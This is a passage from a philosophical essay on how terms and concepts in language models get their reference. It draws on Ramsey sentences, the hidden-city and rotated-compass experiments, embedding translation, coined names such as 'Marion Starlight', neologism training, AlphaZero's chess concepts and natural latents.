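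The two known words also determine which meaning each word in a pair has. Suppose we know only that one pair is about temperature and the other is about health. We could swap the meanings of "hot" and "cold", and all the definitions would still hold as long as "fever" meant a chill. We could also swap the meanings of "ill" and "well", so four interpretations would fit. Knowing one word from each pair leaves only one interpretation.

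Real dictionaries have an enormous number of loops, and nobody knows a fast method that finds the smallest set for every graph. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found the smallest sets for two small dictionaries and nearly optimal sets for two large ones.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
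| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain less than 2% of the words. By comparison, editors at Cambridge and Longman tried to write all their dictionary definitions with a list of 2,000 common words, and neither team kept to it completely.

These figures come from a calculation rather than a test, so there is no chance level to compare them with. They may be too low, because the calculation assumes that a definition gives a reader the whole meaning of a word. It also counts only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) points out that if more meanings were included, a program would have to work out which one applies in each definition. The calculation assumes that the reader already knows words like "not", without which the five-word dictionary would be useless.

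But the figures could also be too high, because circular definitions can sometimes determine what their terms mean. If x is 2 more than y, and y is half of x, each definition depends on the other, but together they imply that x is 4 and y is 2. Lewis's method of defining several T-terms at once allows for this, but looking words up one at a time does not.

### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a language model could identify an unknown term from its relations to known ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about places with coded names. For example, City 50337 was about 11,800 km from Santiago and north of Kinshasa. The code stood for Paris, but none of the statements named it. The researchers then asked the model which city it was.

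The statements have the form of a Ramsey sentence with one variable:

∃x (x is a city ∧ x is about 16,900 km from Sydney ∧ x is about 11,800 km from Santiago ∧ x is north of Kinshasa ∧ …)

The variable x replaces the T-term, "City 50337". The O-terms are the names of the known cities and the words for distance and direction. Paris is the realizer. Strictly speaking, the experiment had five variables, because the model learned about five coded cities together and some statements compared them with each other.

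The O-terms determine the answer by geometry. The distance from Sydney puts x on a circle around Sydney. A circle around Santiago crosses the first one in at most two places, and a third distance usually rules one of them out. The researchers made this harder by adding random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounding them to the nearest 100 km. But they compared each coded city with 500 known ones, so the model had plenty of evidence to combine. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just infer the answer from a nearby city.

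The five cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Over ten training runs, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It would have scored 20% if it had learned the five cities but not which code stood for which city. The researchers also asked about typical foods, giving five options, four of them from countries near the right one. The model gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, where guessing would give 20%. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it did no better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 after the same training.

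The choice of famous cities mattered because the trained models' answers depended on how prominent a city was in their earlier training, as well as on which city fitted the distances. The models answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even after the researchers added distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

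In another task from the same paper, the model had to work out several unknowns from their relations to each other, which were stated in arithmetic terms with their usual meanings. Each unknown was either 0 or 1, and the training examples gave only whether the sum of some of them was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google whose internal states can be inspected. When they trained small additions to every layer, the model almost never identified the cities. Training an addition to one middle layer worked some of the time. Learning a single vector and adding it to the model's state wherever the code appeared also worked.

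Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, for example, and that training steers the code towards it. If so, training finds a realizer among the model's existing concepts rather than building a new one. The evidence is incomplete. The learned vectors didn't point from the code's representation towards the real city's, and repeated runs produced quite different vectors.

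Researchers have since extended this kind of experiment beyond hidden cities and numbers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines whether models can use facts from earlier training to infer what explains examples they see later. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century in other contexts too. The training examples fit "uses old names for birds" just as well as "lives in the nineteenth century", so something else about the model or its training must have favoured the broader description.

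### Compass words in a rotated world

The true distance from Paris to Sydney may appear many times in GPT-3.5's training data. The added errors prevent exact matches with that data, but memorized distances could still have helped the model. Patel and Pavlick (2022) designed a control for this problem in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*.

The models received small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. For colours, they received three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, along with the colour's name. The model then had to name a new grid or colour. In the harder tests, the correct word never occurred in the examples. A model might receive examples of north, east and northeast, and have to name south, west and southwest.

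As a control, Patel and Pavlick rotated the world. If every direction turns clockwise by 90 degrees, "north" labels what we call east, "east" labels south, and so on. North is still opposite south, so a model that relies on relations among the words should do as well as before, while one that has memorized where north usually is should fail. They also tried scrambled worlds, where the words were assigned at random and relations learned from text would not help.

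The table gives the scores of GPT-3, the largest model they tested.

| What the model had to name | Original | Rotated | Scrambled | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position words from the examples, in new grids | 45% | 44% | 16% | 16% |
| Compass words from the examples, in new grids | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| New position words | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| New compass words | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
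| New colours, unlike most of those shown | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0.3% |
| New colours, chosen at random | 42% | 41% | 14% | 0.3% |

The model saw 20 examples in the tests with new grids and 63 or 70 in the tests with colours. Its scores were nearly the same in the original and rotated worlds and much lower in the scrambled ones. This is strong evidence that it used relations among the words. The smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, stayed close to chance on directions.

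The scores for new words are less impressive than they look because the marking was lenient. An answer was correct if it contained any part of the right name, so "red" counted for "deep Tuscan red". When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, GPT-3's score for new compass words fell to 10%, which is below chance. The stricter rule may have rejected some right answers because extra words followed them. After seeing only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 correctly named compound directions such as northeast just 12% of the time. Newer models might do much better on all these tests.

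In principle, two examples are enough to place the four main directions. The relations "opposite" and "next to" stay the same under eight rearrangements of the compass: the four rotations, each with or without a mirror reflection. If we know where north is, two rearrangements remain, because east and west could still swap. If we also know where east is, only one remains.

The rotated worlds also separate how direction words relate to each other from what they refer to. In a rotated world, "north" refers to what we call east because the examples in the prompt use it that way. The model learned from its corpus how the words relate, but those relations are the same in every rotation, so the examples must determine which direction each word refers to.

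### Matching the words of two languages

Another way to place unknown words is to compare them with the words of a second language. A word embedding is a vector that a program calculates for a word from the words that occur around it. If we make English embeddings from English text and Spanish embeddings from Spanish text, a single matrix can roughly convert the English vectors into the Spanish ones. We can calculate the matrix from a list of known pairs, such as "dog" and "perro". To translate an English word that isn't on the list, we multiply its vector by the matrix and look for the Spanish word with the nearest vector.

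Researchers used 5,000 word pairs in 2013, but by 2017 they had reduced this to 50, and then to just the numerals that two languages share, according to *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020). *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018) reports that even 25 pairs could produce a good mapping. The method calculates a rough matrix from the known pairs, uses it to translate more words, adds those translations to the list, and recalculates the matrix.

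The same paper then tried using no known pairs. Each word is more similar to some words in its own language than to others, and the paper observes that the distribution of these similarity values differs from word to word. Two words with nearly the same distribution, one from each language, are therefore plausible translations, and comparing the distributions doesn't require knowing what any of the words mean.

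Suppose that in one language the similarity between sport and cooking is 0.1, between sport and medicine 0.3, and between cooking and medicine 0.5. In the other language, the similarity between topics A and B is 0.3, between B and C 0.5, and between A and C 0.1. Only one of the six ways to pair the topics makes all the numbers agree: A is sport, B is medicine and C is cooking. If all the similarities were 0.3, all six pairings would fit, just as all six orders of the doctor's three germs did. Matching therefore requires an irregular pattern that is nearly the same in both languages.

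*A Survey Of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017) reports that this second requirement fails for distant languages. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020), every method did well on English with Spanish, French, Italian or German. On English to Thai, none of the older methods reached 1% accuracy, and the paper's own method reached 21.6%. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, 21.6% is far above chance, but the method still gets most words wrong. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (2019) describes similar failures for English and Finnish, and for corpora on different subjects, such as parliamentary debates and medicine.

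A modest list of known word pairs helps map one language's words onto another's. *Neural Cross-Lingual Relation Extraction Based on Bilingual Word Embedding Mapping* (2019) measured how well a program trained in English could find relations between people and things mentioned in text in other languages. For most languages, the gains levelled off at about 1,000 pairs. The mapping made without any pairs had the lowest average accuracy of those compared.

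### Translating between models without pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to whole sentences in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They used models that turn a sentence into a vector, and trained a translator from one model's vectors to another's on a million pieces of text for each model, with no text in common. The translator had to produce vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones, preserve the similarities between sentences, and roughly recover each original vector when translating back.

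They tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new texts. For each text, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the second model's vector for that text than to its vector for any other text in the batch. Guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time. Between models with different underlying architectures, the translator succeeded 82% to 100% of the time. Some models with the same architecture had such similar vectors that no translation was necessary, so high scores between those models are weak evidence that the translator works.

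Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, obtained scores of 96% to 100% with a much simpler method and only 60,000 sentences in all. The method resembles the example with three topics:

1. Sort each model's sentence vectors into 20 clusters, and calculate how similar the clusters are to each other.
2. Search for the pairing of the two sets of clusters that makes their similarities agree best. There are 20! possible pairings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.
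3. Describe every sentence by its similarity to each cluster, and use these descriptions to find approximate matches between the two models' sentences.
4. Calculate a matrix from the matches, and improve it by repeated matching.

In the third step, the clusters serve as reference points, as the known cities did for Paris. Nobody has to say what the clusters are about, because the second step pairs them using the similarities alone. Dar repeats the clustering 30 times because a single attempt can go wrong.

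These methods also have limits. When Jha and colleagues applied a translator trained on general text to medical records, its success rate fell to between 1% and 60% for models with different architectures. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. For one pair of models, the translator succeeded 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors from the first model, but only 1% of the time with 10,000. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that representations of rare words match less closely across language models than those of common words. Terms with little text about them, which may be the ones we most need to place, are therefore likely to be the hardest to match.

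*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) identifies one situation in which matching should work. Its theorem covers networks that learn from pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing. If two such networks receive different kinds of input from one world, and their pairs relate the same states of that world, their representations will be the same except for a rotation. But the theorem assumes that the inputs come from one world, so agreement between networks doesn't by itself prove that their inputs share a world.

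### Where the candidates come from

In all of these scored tests, the right answer was already on a list. People had named the cities, directions and colours, and in the matching experiments the candidates came from another language or another model. The tests therefore measure whether relations can pick one candidate out of many. This is part of fixing reference, and Newman's objection shows that it can fail. The tests don't cover the village doctor's situation, in which there was no list that included "bacteria".

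Suppose City 50337 had been an unmapped settlement. The words "distance", "north" and "Sydney" would have kept their meaning, so the distances would still have picked out a location, and the code could have referred to it. But the model would have had no name to give, and a test that required one would have counted this as a failure.

A list from another model helps only if its entries already refer to something. For example, we can learn what Spanish words refer to by matching them to English words, because people have already settled what the English words refer to.

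A model can also succeed at a task without settling what the terms refer to. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), tokens stand for the elements of an algebraic system, and the assignment changes with every sequence, so the model has to infer how the tokens combine from the examples it is given. Suppose three tokens stand for turning a triangle by 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every equation about combining these turns remains true if we swap 120 and 240, so a model could complete all the equations correctly even though they don't determine which token means 120 and which means 240.

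One task in *Connecting the Dots* comes closer to a concept without a word. The researchers trained a model on the outputs of two hidden functions without naming them or mentioning that there were two. When asked which functions it had learned, the model scored poorly but above the baseline. Even in this task, it chose its answers from options the researchers had written.

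## Concepts a model infers without a human word for them

City 50337 was Paris under another name, so people already had a word for it. A model can also form a concept that nobody had a word for, which leaves it no earlier human usage to learn from. It may coin a name for the concept in its output, or its internal states may track something that its corpus never names.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give facts about them without revealing who they were. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the July 1794 overthrow of the men behind the Terror. The name plausibly refers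 to Maximilien Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its corpus had used that name for him, so the model didn't copy an existing use.

In the other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names some of its parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. Suppose it draws two towers and calls one of them Brindle. Nobody had named that tower before, because it didn't exist until the model drew it.

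These names are a problem for bibliotechnism. If a model has no intentions and only transmits what people wrote, people must somehow be the source of what its new names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which they might be:

- People who rate a model's answers during training push it towards human goals, which might connect its new names to things. But a model without this training could probably do both tasks well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer.
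- The makers of a very precise thermometer intend every reading to stand for a temperature, even one that nobody has ever thought about. A model's makers might have an equally general intention about names. This runs into the earlier problem of two teams that build the same model for different purposes.
- The person who writes the prompt may intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the text. But a program that generates random prompts could hit on the same request by chance. Nobody would then have intended anything, yet "Marion Starlight" would seem to refer to Robespierre all the same.
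- Readers might give the name its meaning. On a theory by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, words mean, roughly, whatever would give their interpreters the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but they think it covers too much. Imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak doesn't mean rain.

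The problem disappears if models have intentions, because on Kripke's theory people introduce a name by intending it to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this is more plausible than it sounds if interpretationism is true. On this view, which they trace to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must predict accurately, apply in a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. The hypothesis that an apple wants to fall fails because we can't tell when it wants to fall except by watching it. Attributing beliefs to a language model works better. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody could predict this from the model's billions of parameters,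 but it is easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes what we told it.

They conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have intentions in this sense, which requires neither consciousness nor much intelligence. The evidence is only as good as the judgement that the names refer, and they have some sympathy for the view that the names don't. Interpretationism also leaves open how to find out whom the model intended, and we have little to go on except what it writes about Marion Starlight.

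### A description in anchored words

The proposal about text suggests a fifth answer, which Lederman and Mahowald don't discuss and which is a reconstruction, like the proposal itself. We can treat "Marion Starlight" as a T-term and the model's text as its theory. Every other word in the text is anchored, so we can replace the name with a variable:

∃x (x was born in the 18th century ∧ x served on the Committee of Public Safety ∧ x died in the Thermidorian Reaction ∧ …)

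If exactly one person fits the description, the name refers to that person. Human writers are still the source of the reference, because they settled what all the other words refer to. The model doesn't need to have intentions. This answer also excludes the frog, because its croak comes with no description. It covers Brindle too, if the model describes Brindle as the tower on the left.

Much of the actual description fits three men. Robespierre, Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon were all born in the 18th century, served on the Committee, and died on the guillotine on 28 July 1794. Only the paranoia and the pamphlet can distinguish them, and Robespierre was better known for speeches than for pamphlets. If he wrote no famous pamphlet against the monarchy, perhaps nobody fits the whole description. Lewis allows for theories that are nearly right, so the name could still refer to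 Robespierre if he fits better than anyone else.

A false description causes more trouble when it fits somebody else. Suppose the model had written that Marion Starlight was a radical journalist whom Charlotte Corday stabbed to death in the bath. This is true of Jean-Paul Marat, but suppose the model answers "Robespierre" whenever we ask it to reveal the name. Most people would call the text a mistake about Robespierre, just as Luke's message was a mistake about Peano and not a truth about Gödel. On the descriptive answer, however, the text is a correct account of Marat.

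A causal version of the answer can handle this case. Suppose a program replaces "Robespierre" with "Xq7" throughout a biography. The text is still about Robespierre, even where it is false, because each "Xq7" stands in for his name. A language model might do something similar if the states that lead it to write "Marion Starlight" depend on its states for "Robespierre". Researchers could test this by swapping in the states for Georges Danton partway through and checking whether the facts change to Danton's. If they do, the coined name stands in for the old one and refers to the same person. If researchers find no such dependence, the model may never have represented a particular person, and only the description is left to determine whom the name refers to.

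Brindle has no older name to identify it. If the model calls it "the taller tower, on the left" and the taller tower is on the right, the description fits neither tower. Later uses may settle which tower is Brindle, for instance if the model adds a flag to the left tower and then describes Brindle's flag. Otherwise, there may be no fact about which one it is.

### One realizer, several or none

An inferred concept has even less to work with, since it lacks a coined name as well as an old one. Suppose researchers find a state in a model trained on hospital notes that is active for certain patients and matches no word in the corpus. They label it K, study how it affects the model's predictions, and express the result in anchored words:

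1. Only people who live in newly plastered houses have K.
2. K causes a cough that is worse at night.
3. K goes away within a week of moving out.

The Ramsey sentence is that there is some condition X of which all three claims are true. It still has content because "causes" and "live in" keep their meaning. What K refers to depends on how many conditions satisfy all three claims.

If only one condition fits the three claims, say an allergy to a mould that grows in damp plaster, then K refers to that allergy, even if no doctor has heard of it or named it. Doctors who later discover the allergy by their own methods won't have to decide whether to call it K. Butterfield and Gomes stress that Lewis's method makes such an identity the conclusion of an argument. In the standard example, everyday psychology implies that pain is the state with a certain role, and neurophysiology implies that the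 firing of certain nerve fibres is the state with that role, so pain must be the firing of those fibres. Similarly, if K is the condition that fits the three claims, and the mould allergy is the condition that fits them, then K is the mould allergy.

Two conditions might fit equally well, such as the allergy and an irritation caused by lime dust. On Lewis's 1970 account, K would refer to nothing in that case, like "morb" when both the germs and the well water fit. On an account like Leitgeb's treatment of "mass", K would refer to one of the two, but nothing would settle which. "K causes a cough" would be true whichever one K referred to, but "K is an allergy" would be true only if K referred to the allergy. Adding a claim about whether allergy medicine helps could distinguish the two conditions.

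There might also be no such condition for K to refer to. Perhaps one consultant, whose patients come from a new housing estate, starts every note from a template that mentions plaster and a cough at night. The state could still improve the model's predictions because the template keeps appearing in the notes. Success at predicting text therefore doesn't prove that K is about patients.

### Four accounts of what the concept refers to

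Philosophers could reach at least four verdicts about K, and these differ most when no single condition fits.

| What K refers to | One condition fits | Two conditions fit | None fits, and a template sets off the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its unique realizer | That condition | Nothing | Nothing |
| Any candidate that fits, with no fact about which | That condition | Either one | Nothing |
| The most natural candidate | That condition | The more natural one, if they differ | Nothing, or a natural condition that nearly fits |
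| Whatever the state tracks | That condition, if it sets off the state | Whichever sets off the state | The template |

If an inferred concept needed a unique realizer to refer to anything, hardly any would refer, because more than one candidate almost always fits the claims. If the mould allergy fits the three claims about K, so does "mould allergy in someone born on a weekday", since only people in newly plastered houses have it, it causes the cough, and it goes away when they move. More claims about K might exclude this candidate, but others like it would still fit.

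Accepting indeterminacy avoids this result, but makes it too hard for the model to be right. Suppose it predicts that a new patient has K, and the patient has the mould allergy and was born on a Sunday. The prediction is true on one reading of K and false on the other, so it isn't definitely correct, although any doctor who found the mould would say it was. The problem is worse for concepts that the model connects mainly with each other, because by Ketland's theorem the candidate readings can include almost any arrangement of the right number of things.

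Lewis's notion of natural properties was meant for this kind of problem. Natural properties make things resemble each other and help explain what they do, while other properties are arbitrary collections. Having a mould allergy is a more natural property than having one and being born on a weekday, because the day of birth has nothing to do with the cough. In the village with 100 patients, T had more than a billion possible extensions, but most of them match no condition a doctor would recognise. If only natural properties count as candidates, a few well-chosen claims may leave just one.

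Models sometimes learn things that aren't natural, such as one consultant's template. If we assume that every state stands for the most natural thing that roughly fits, we may credit a model with a medical insight when it has only learned how a hospital writes its notes. We also have no clear way to rank allergies and irritations by naturalness, since both are far from fundamental physics.

A causal account avoids this mistake because it is based on what sets off the state. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, K can refer to the allergy if the state carries information about the allergy and has the function of doing so, even if nobody, including the model, can describe the allergy.

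The main difficulty is identifying which of K's causes it represents, since many things help to set it off, including the mould, the cough and the doctor's writing habits. English speakers have settled which cause of the fever state the word "fever" refers to, but nobody has ever used a word for K. As with the fever state, the function that training gives K may not settle which cause it represents.

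Researchers could look for cases in which one of these causes is present without the other. If the state is active for patients with the allergy in many hospitals, however their doctors write, and inactive when the template appears without the allergy, then K is more plausibly about the allergy. Such a test combines the accounts by using a description to choose where to look, naturalness to limit the candidates worth testing, and causal evidence to choose among them. If all three point to the same condition, K has about as definite a reference as "neutrino" had when Pauli proposed the particle. If they point to different conditions, there may be no fact about what K refers to.

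### Teaching a model new words

We could also give the concept a new word and ask the model what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Each new word had its own vector, and training adjusted only these vectors. The training data paired questions with answers of a certain kind, such as flattering or single-sentence answers, and each question ended by using the new word to ask for that kind of answer.

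The experiment covered seven simple concepts, using 700 questions with three answers each for training and 100 other questions for testing. The score measures how far the new word closed the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers, as a percentage. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

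Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to explain the new words, although it had never been given a description of them. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma replied that such answers show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single explanation of each word. The researchers then replaced the word in the prompt with its explanation and measured whether the effect was the same. They also tested one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

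| Kind of answer | New word | Explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This is an impressive result for explanations that nobody trained the model to give, but an explanation can have the same effect as a word without having the same meaning. The explanation for wrong answers scored 127% because it went further than the word did and included instructions for Gemma to reply with random words, misspellings or a refusal. Gemini may also have described the style of Gemma's answers instead of summarizing their content about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

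Gemma suggested an especially strange synonym for the single-sentence word, "lack". When asked for "a lack answer", Gemma shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened its answers from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. A model may therefore explain an inferred concept in familiar words that affect the model in ways no reader would expect. This doesn't show that models misuse "lack" in "a lack of sleep", because human use gives "a lack answer" no settled meaning that they could get wrong.

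Most of these concepts began as instructions in English, such as to flatter the user, so the experiment mainly tested whether a model could recover a human concept. One other concept came closer to having no human word. Hewitt and colleagues sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those that Gemini gave a higher average probability than a reference answer. We can state this rule, but no ordinary word describes the answers it selects. They trained a new word for these "likely" answers together with words for short answers and for answers with more numbers. Gemma gave a likely answer 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28% of the time when prompted with five examples instead.

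Much of this effect may be due to brevity. When Gemma was asked for likely answers, 63% of its answers were also short. Asking only for short answers produced likely ones even more often, 72% of the time. But the word for "likely" may also have captured something besides brevity. When asked only for numbers, Gemma gave likely answers 10% of the time. Asking for likely answers as well raised this to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at 4% to 5%. However, the share of answers with enough numbers fell from 97% to 77%, which may explain part of the increase.

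### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or text, whereas *Connecting the Dots* and the neologism experiments used models trained on human text. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can still read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

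They worked in four steps.

1. For a given position, take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and a line that it rejects. Find a vector v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal states along the preferred and the rejected line. Among the vectors that meet this condition, choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This vector represents whatever the preferred line has more of.
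2. Find other positions that fit the same vector, and use them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chooses different moves in such positions. Keep the concept only if this version improves on further examples. This step, including the search for a suitable earlier version, removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. Try to reconstruct the vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.
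4. Give the grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts, show them AlphaZero's solutions, and then test them on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the same central square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

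| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. With only four players and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, but consider this less likely with players at this level.

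The grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the concepts. Schut and colleagues later tried to describe some of them, but warned that the descriptions might be incomplete and said that a truly new concept may need a new term. So people can apparently learn part of a machine's concept from examples alone, as Lewis learned "magenta" from a crayon mark.

AlphaZero also shows that a concept can be about something definite without any human text behind it. However, its situation is easier than a language model's because it receives as input the chess positions that its concepts are about. The hospital model receives only notes about patients, so it needs something to connect the notes to the illness.

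### When translation must be possible

Experiments can show only that particular concepts have been translated. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions a translation must exist. They consider two agents that observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each use a hidden variable, or latent, to explain why X₁ and X₂ are correlated. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

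- *Mediation.* Once we know Λ, learning X₁ gives us no further information about X₂, and vice versa.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, suppose one of two strains of an illness is going round. Strain A makes 80% of patients cough and strain B makes 20% cough. If X₁ and X₂ are the records of two clinics with 1,000 patients each, we can identify the strain from either set of records, because about 800 patients cough under strain A and about 200 under strain B. Once we know the strain, one clinic's records don't help us predict the other's. The strain is therefore very nearly a natural latent. If each clinic had only one patient, mediation would still hold but redundancy would not, since we can't identify the strain from whether one person coughs. Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas as an example. We can estimate it from any moderately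 large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about a distant one.

Their theorem assumes that both agents give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and each agent's latent meets the mediation condition. The first agent can then guarantee that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever latent the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's latent is natural. "Is a function of" means that anyone who knew the value of the second agent's latent could in principle work out the first's.

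For exact cases, we can prove the "if" direction in a few lines.

1. Let Λ be natural and let Λ′ be the other agent's latent. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix any value of Λ′. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities that are both independent and always equal can't vary.
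4. So each value of Λ′ goes with only one value of Λ, which makes Λ a function of Λ′.

For the other direction, the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, because once you know X₁, looking at it again tells you nothing more about X₂. A translation is then guaranteed only if the first agent's latent is a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

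The theorem still holds approximately if the two conditions hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. One agent tracks the coin's bias and the other tracks the majority result. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

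If people and a model both explain the same clinic records, and the model's K is natural, then K must be a function of whatever people use to explain them. But natural latents don't always exist, and text may have few of them. Two halves of a document share a language, a topic, an author and often a cast of characters. A latent that mediates between the halves has to include everything they share, and for it to be natural, each half alone would have to reveal all of it. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the function that translates people's concepts into K, which could be too complicated for anyone to use.

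As with the matched word embeddings, translating K into another model's states helps only if those states already refer to something. Translating it into "mould allergy" is more informative, but the translation still has to be correct in new hospitals, where the allergy and the template no longer occur together.

### When a concept resists translation

Failing to translate a concept into words doesn't prove that it can't be done. People may not have tried the right words, or the concept may need a description thousands of words long. The grandmasters' scores fell on two concepts, but this could be because the second set of puzzles was harder. An untranslated concept might also be of no interest. Schut and colleagues filtered their initial vectors heavily because they expected many of them to represent familiar ideas or to fit only a single position.

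*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but accuracy could also fall if these layers stored familiar information in a form that the test didn't detect, or discarded what the model no longer needed to choose a move.

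A concept that resists translation could still refer to something. The mould allergy would make people cough whether or not anyone could describe it, and on the causal account K could still refer to it. But this would be hard to check, because we usually find out what a state tracks by describing a candidate and looking for it.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, resistance would be informative in one case. If we could show that a model's latent is natural and that no function of our own latent yields it, not just that we haven't found one, then one of the theorem's other assumptions must be false. Either the model's predictions differ from ours, or our concepts don't fully explain the connection between the two sets of observations. In the second case, we would be missing a concept that we could use, and we would have a good reason to coin a word for it.
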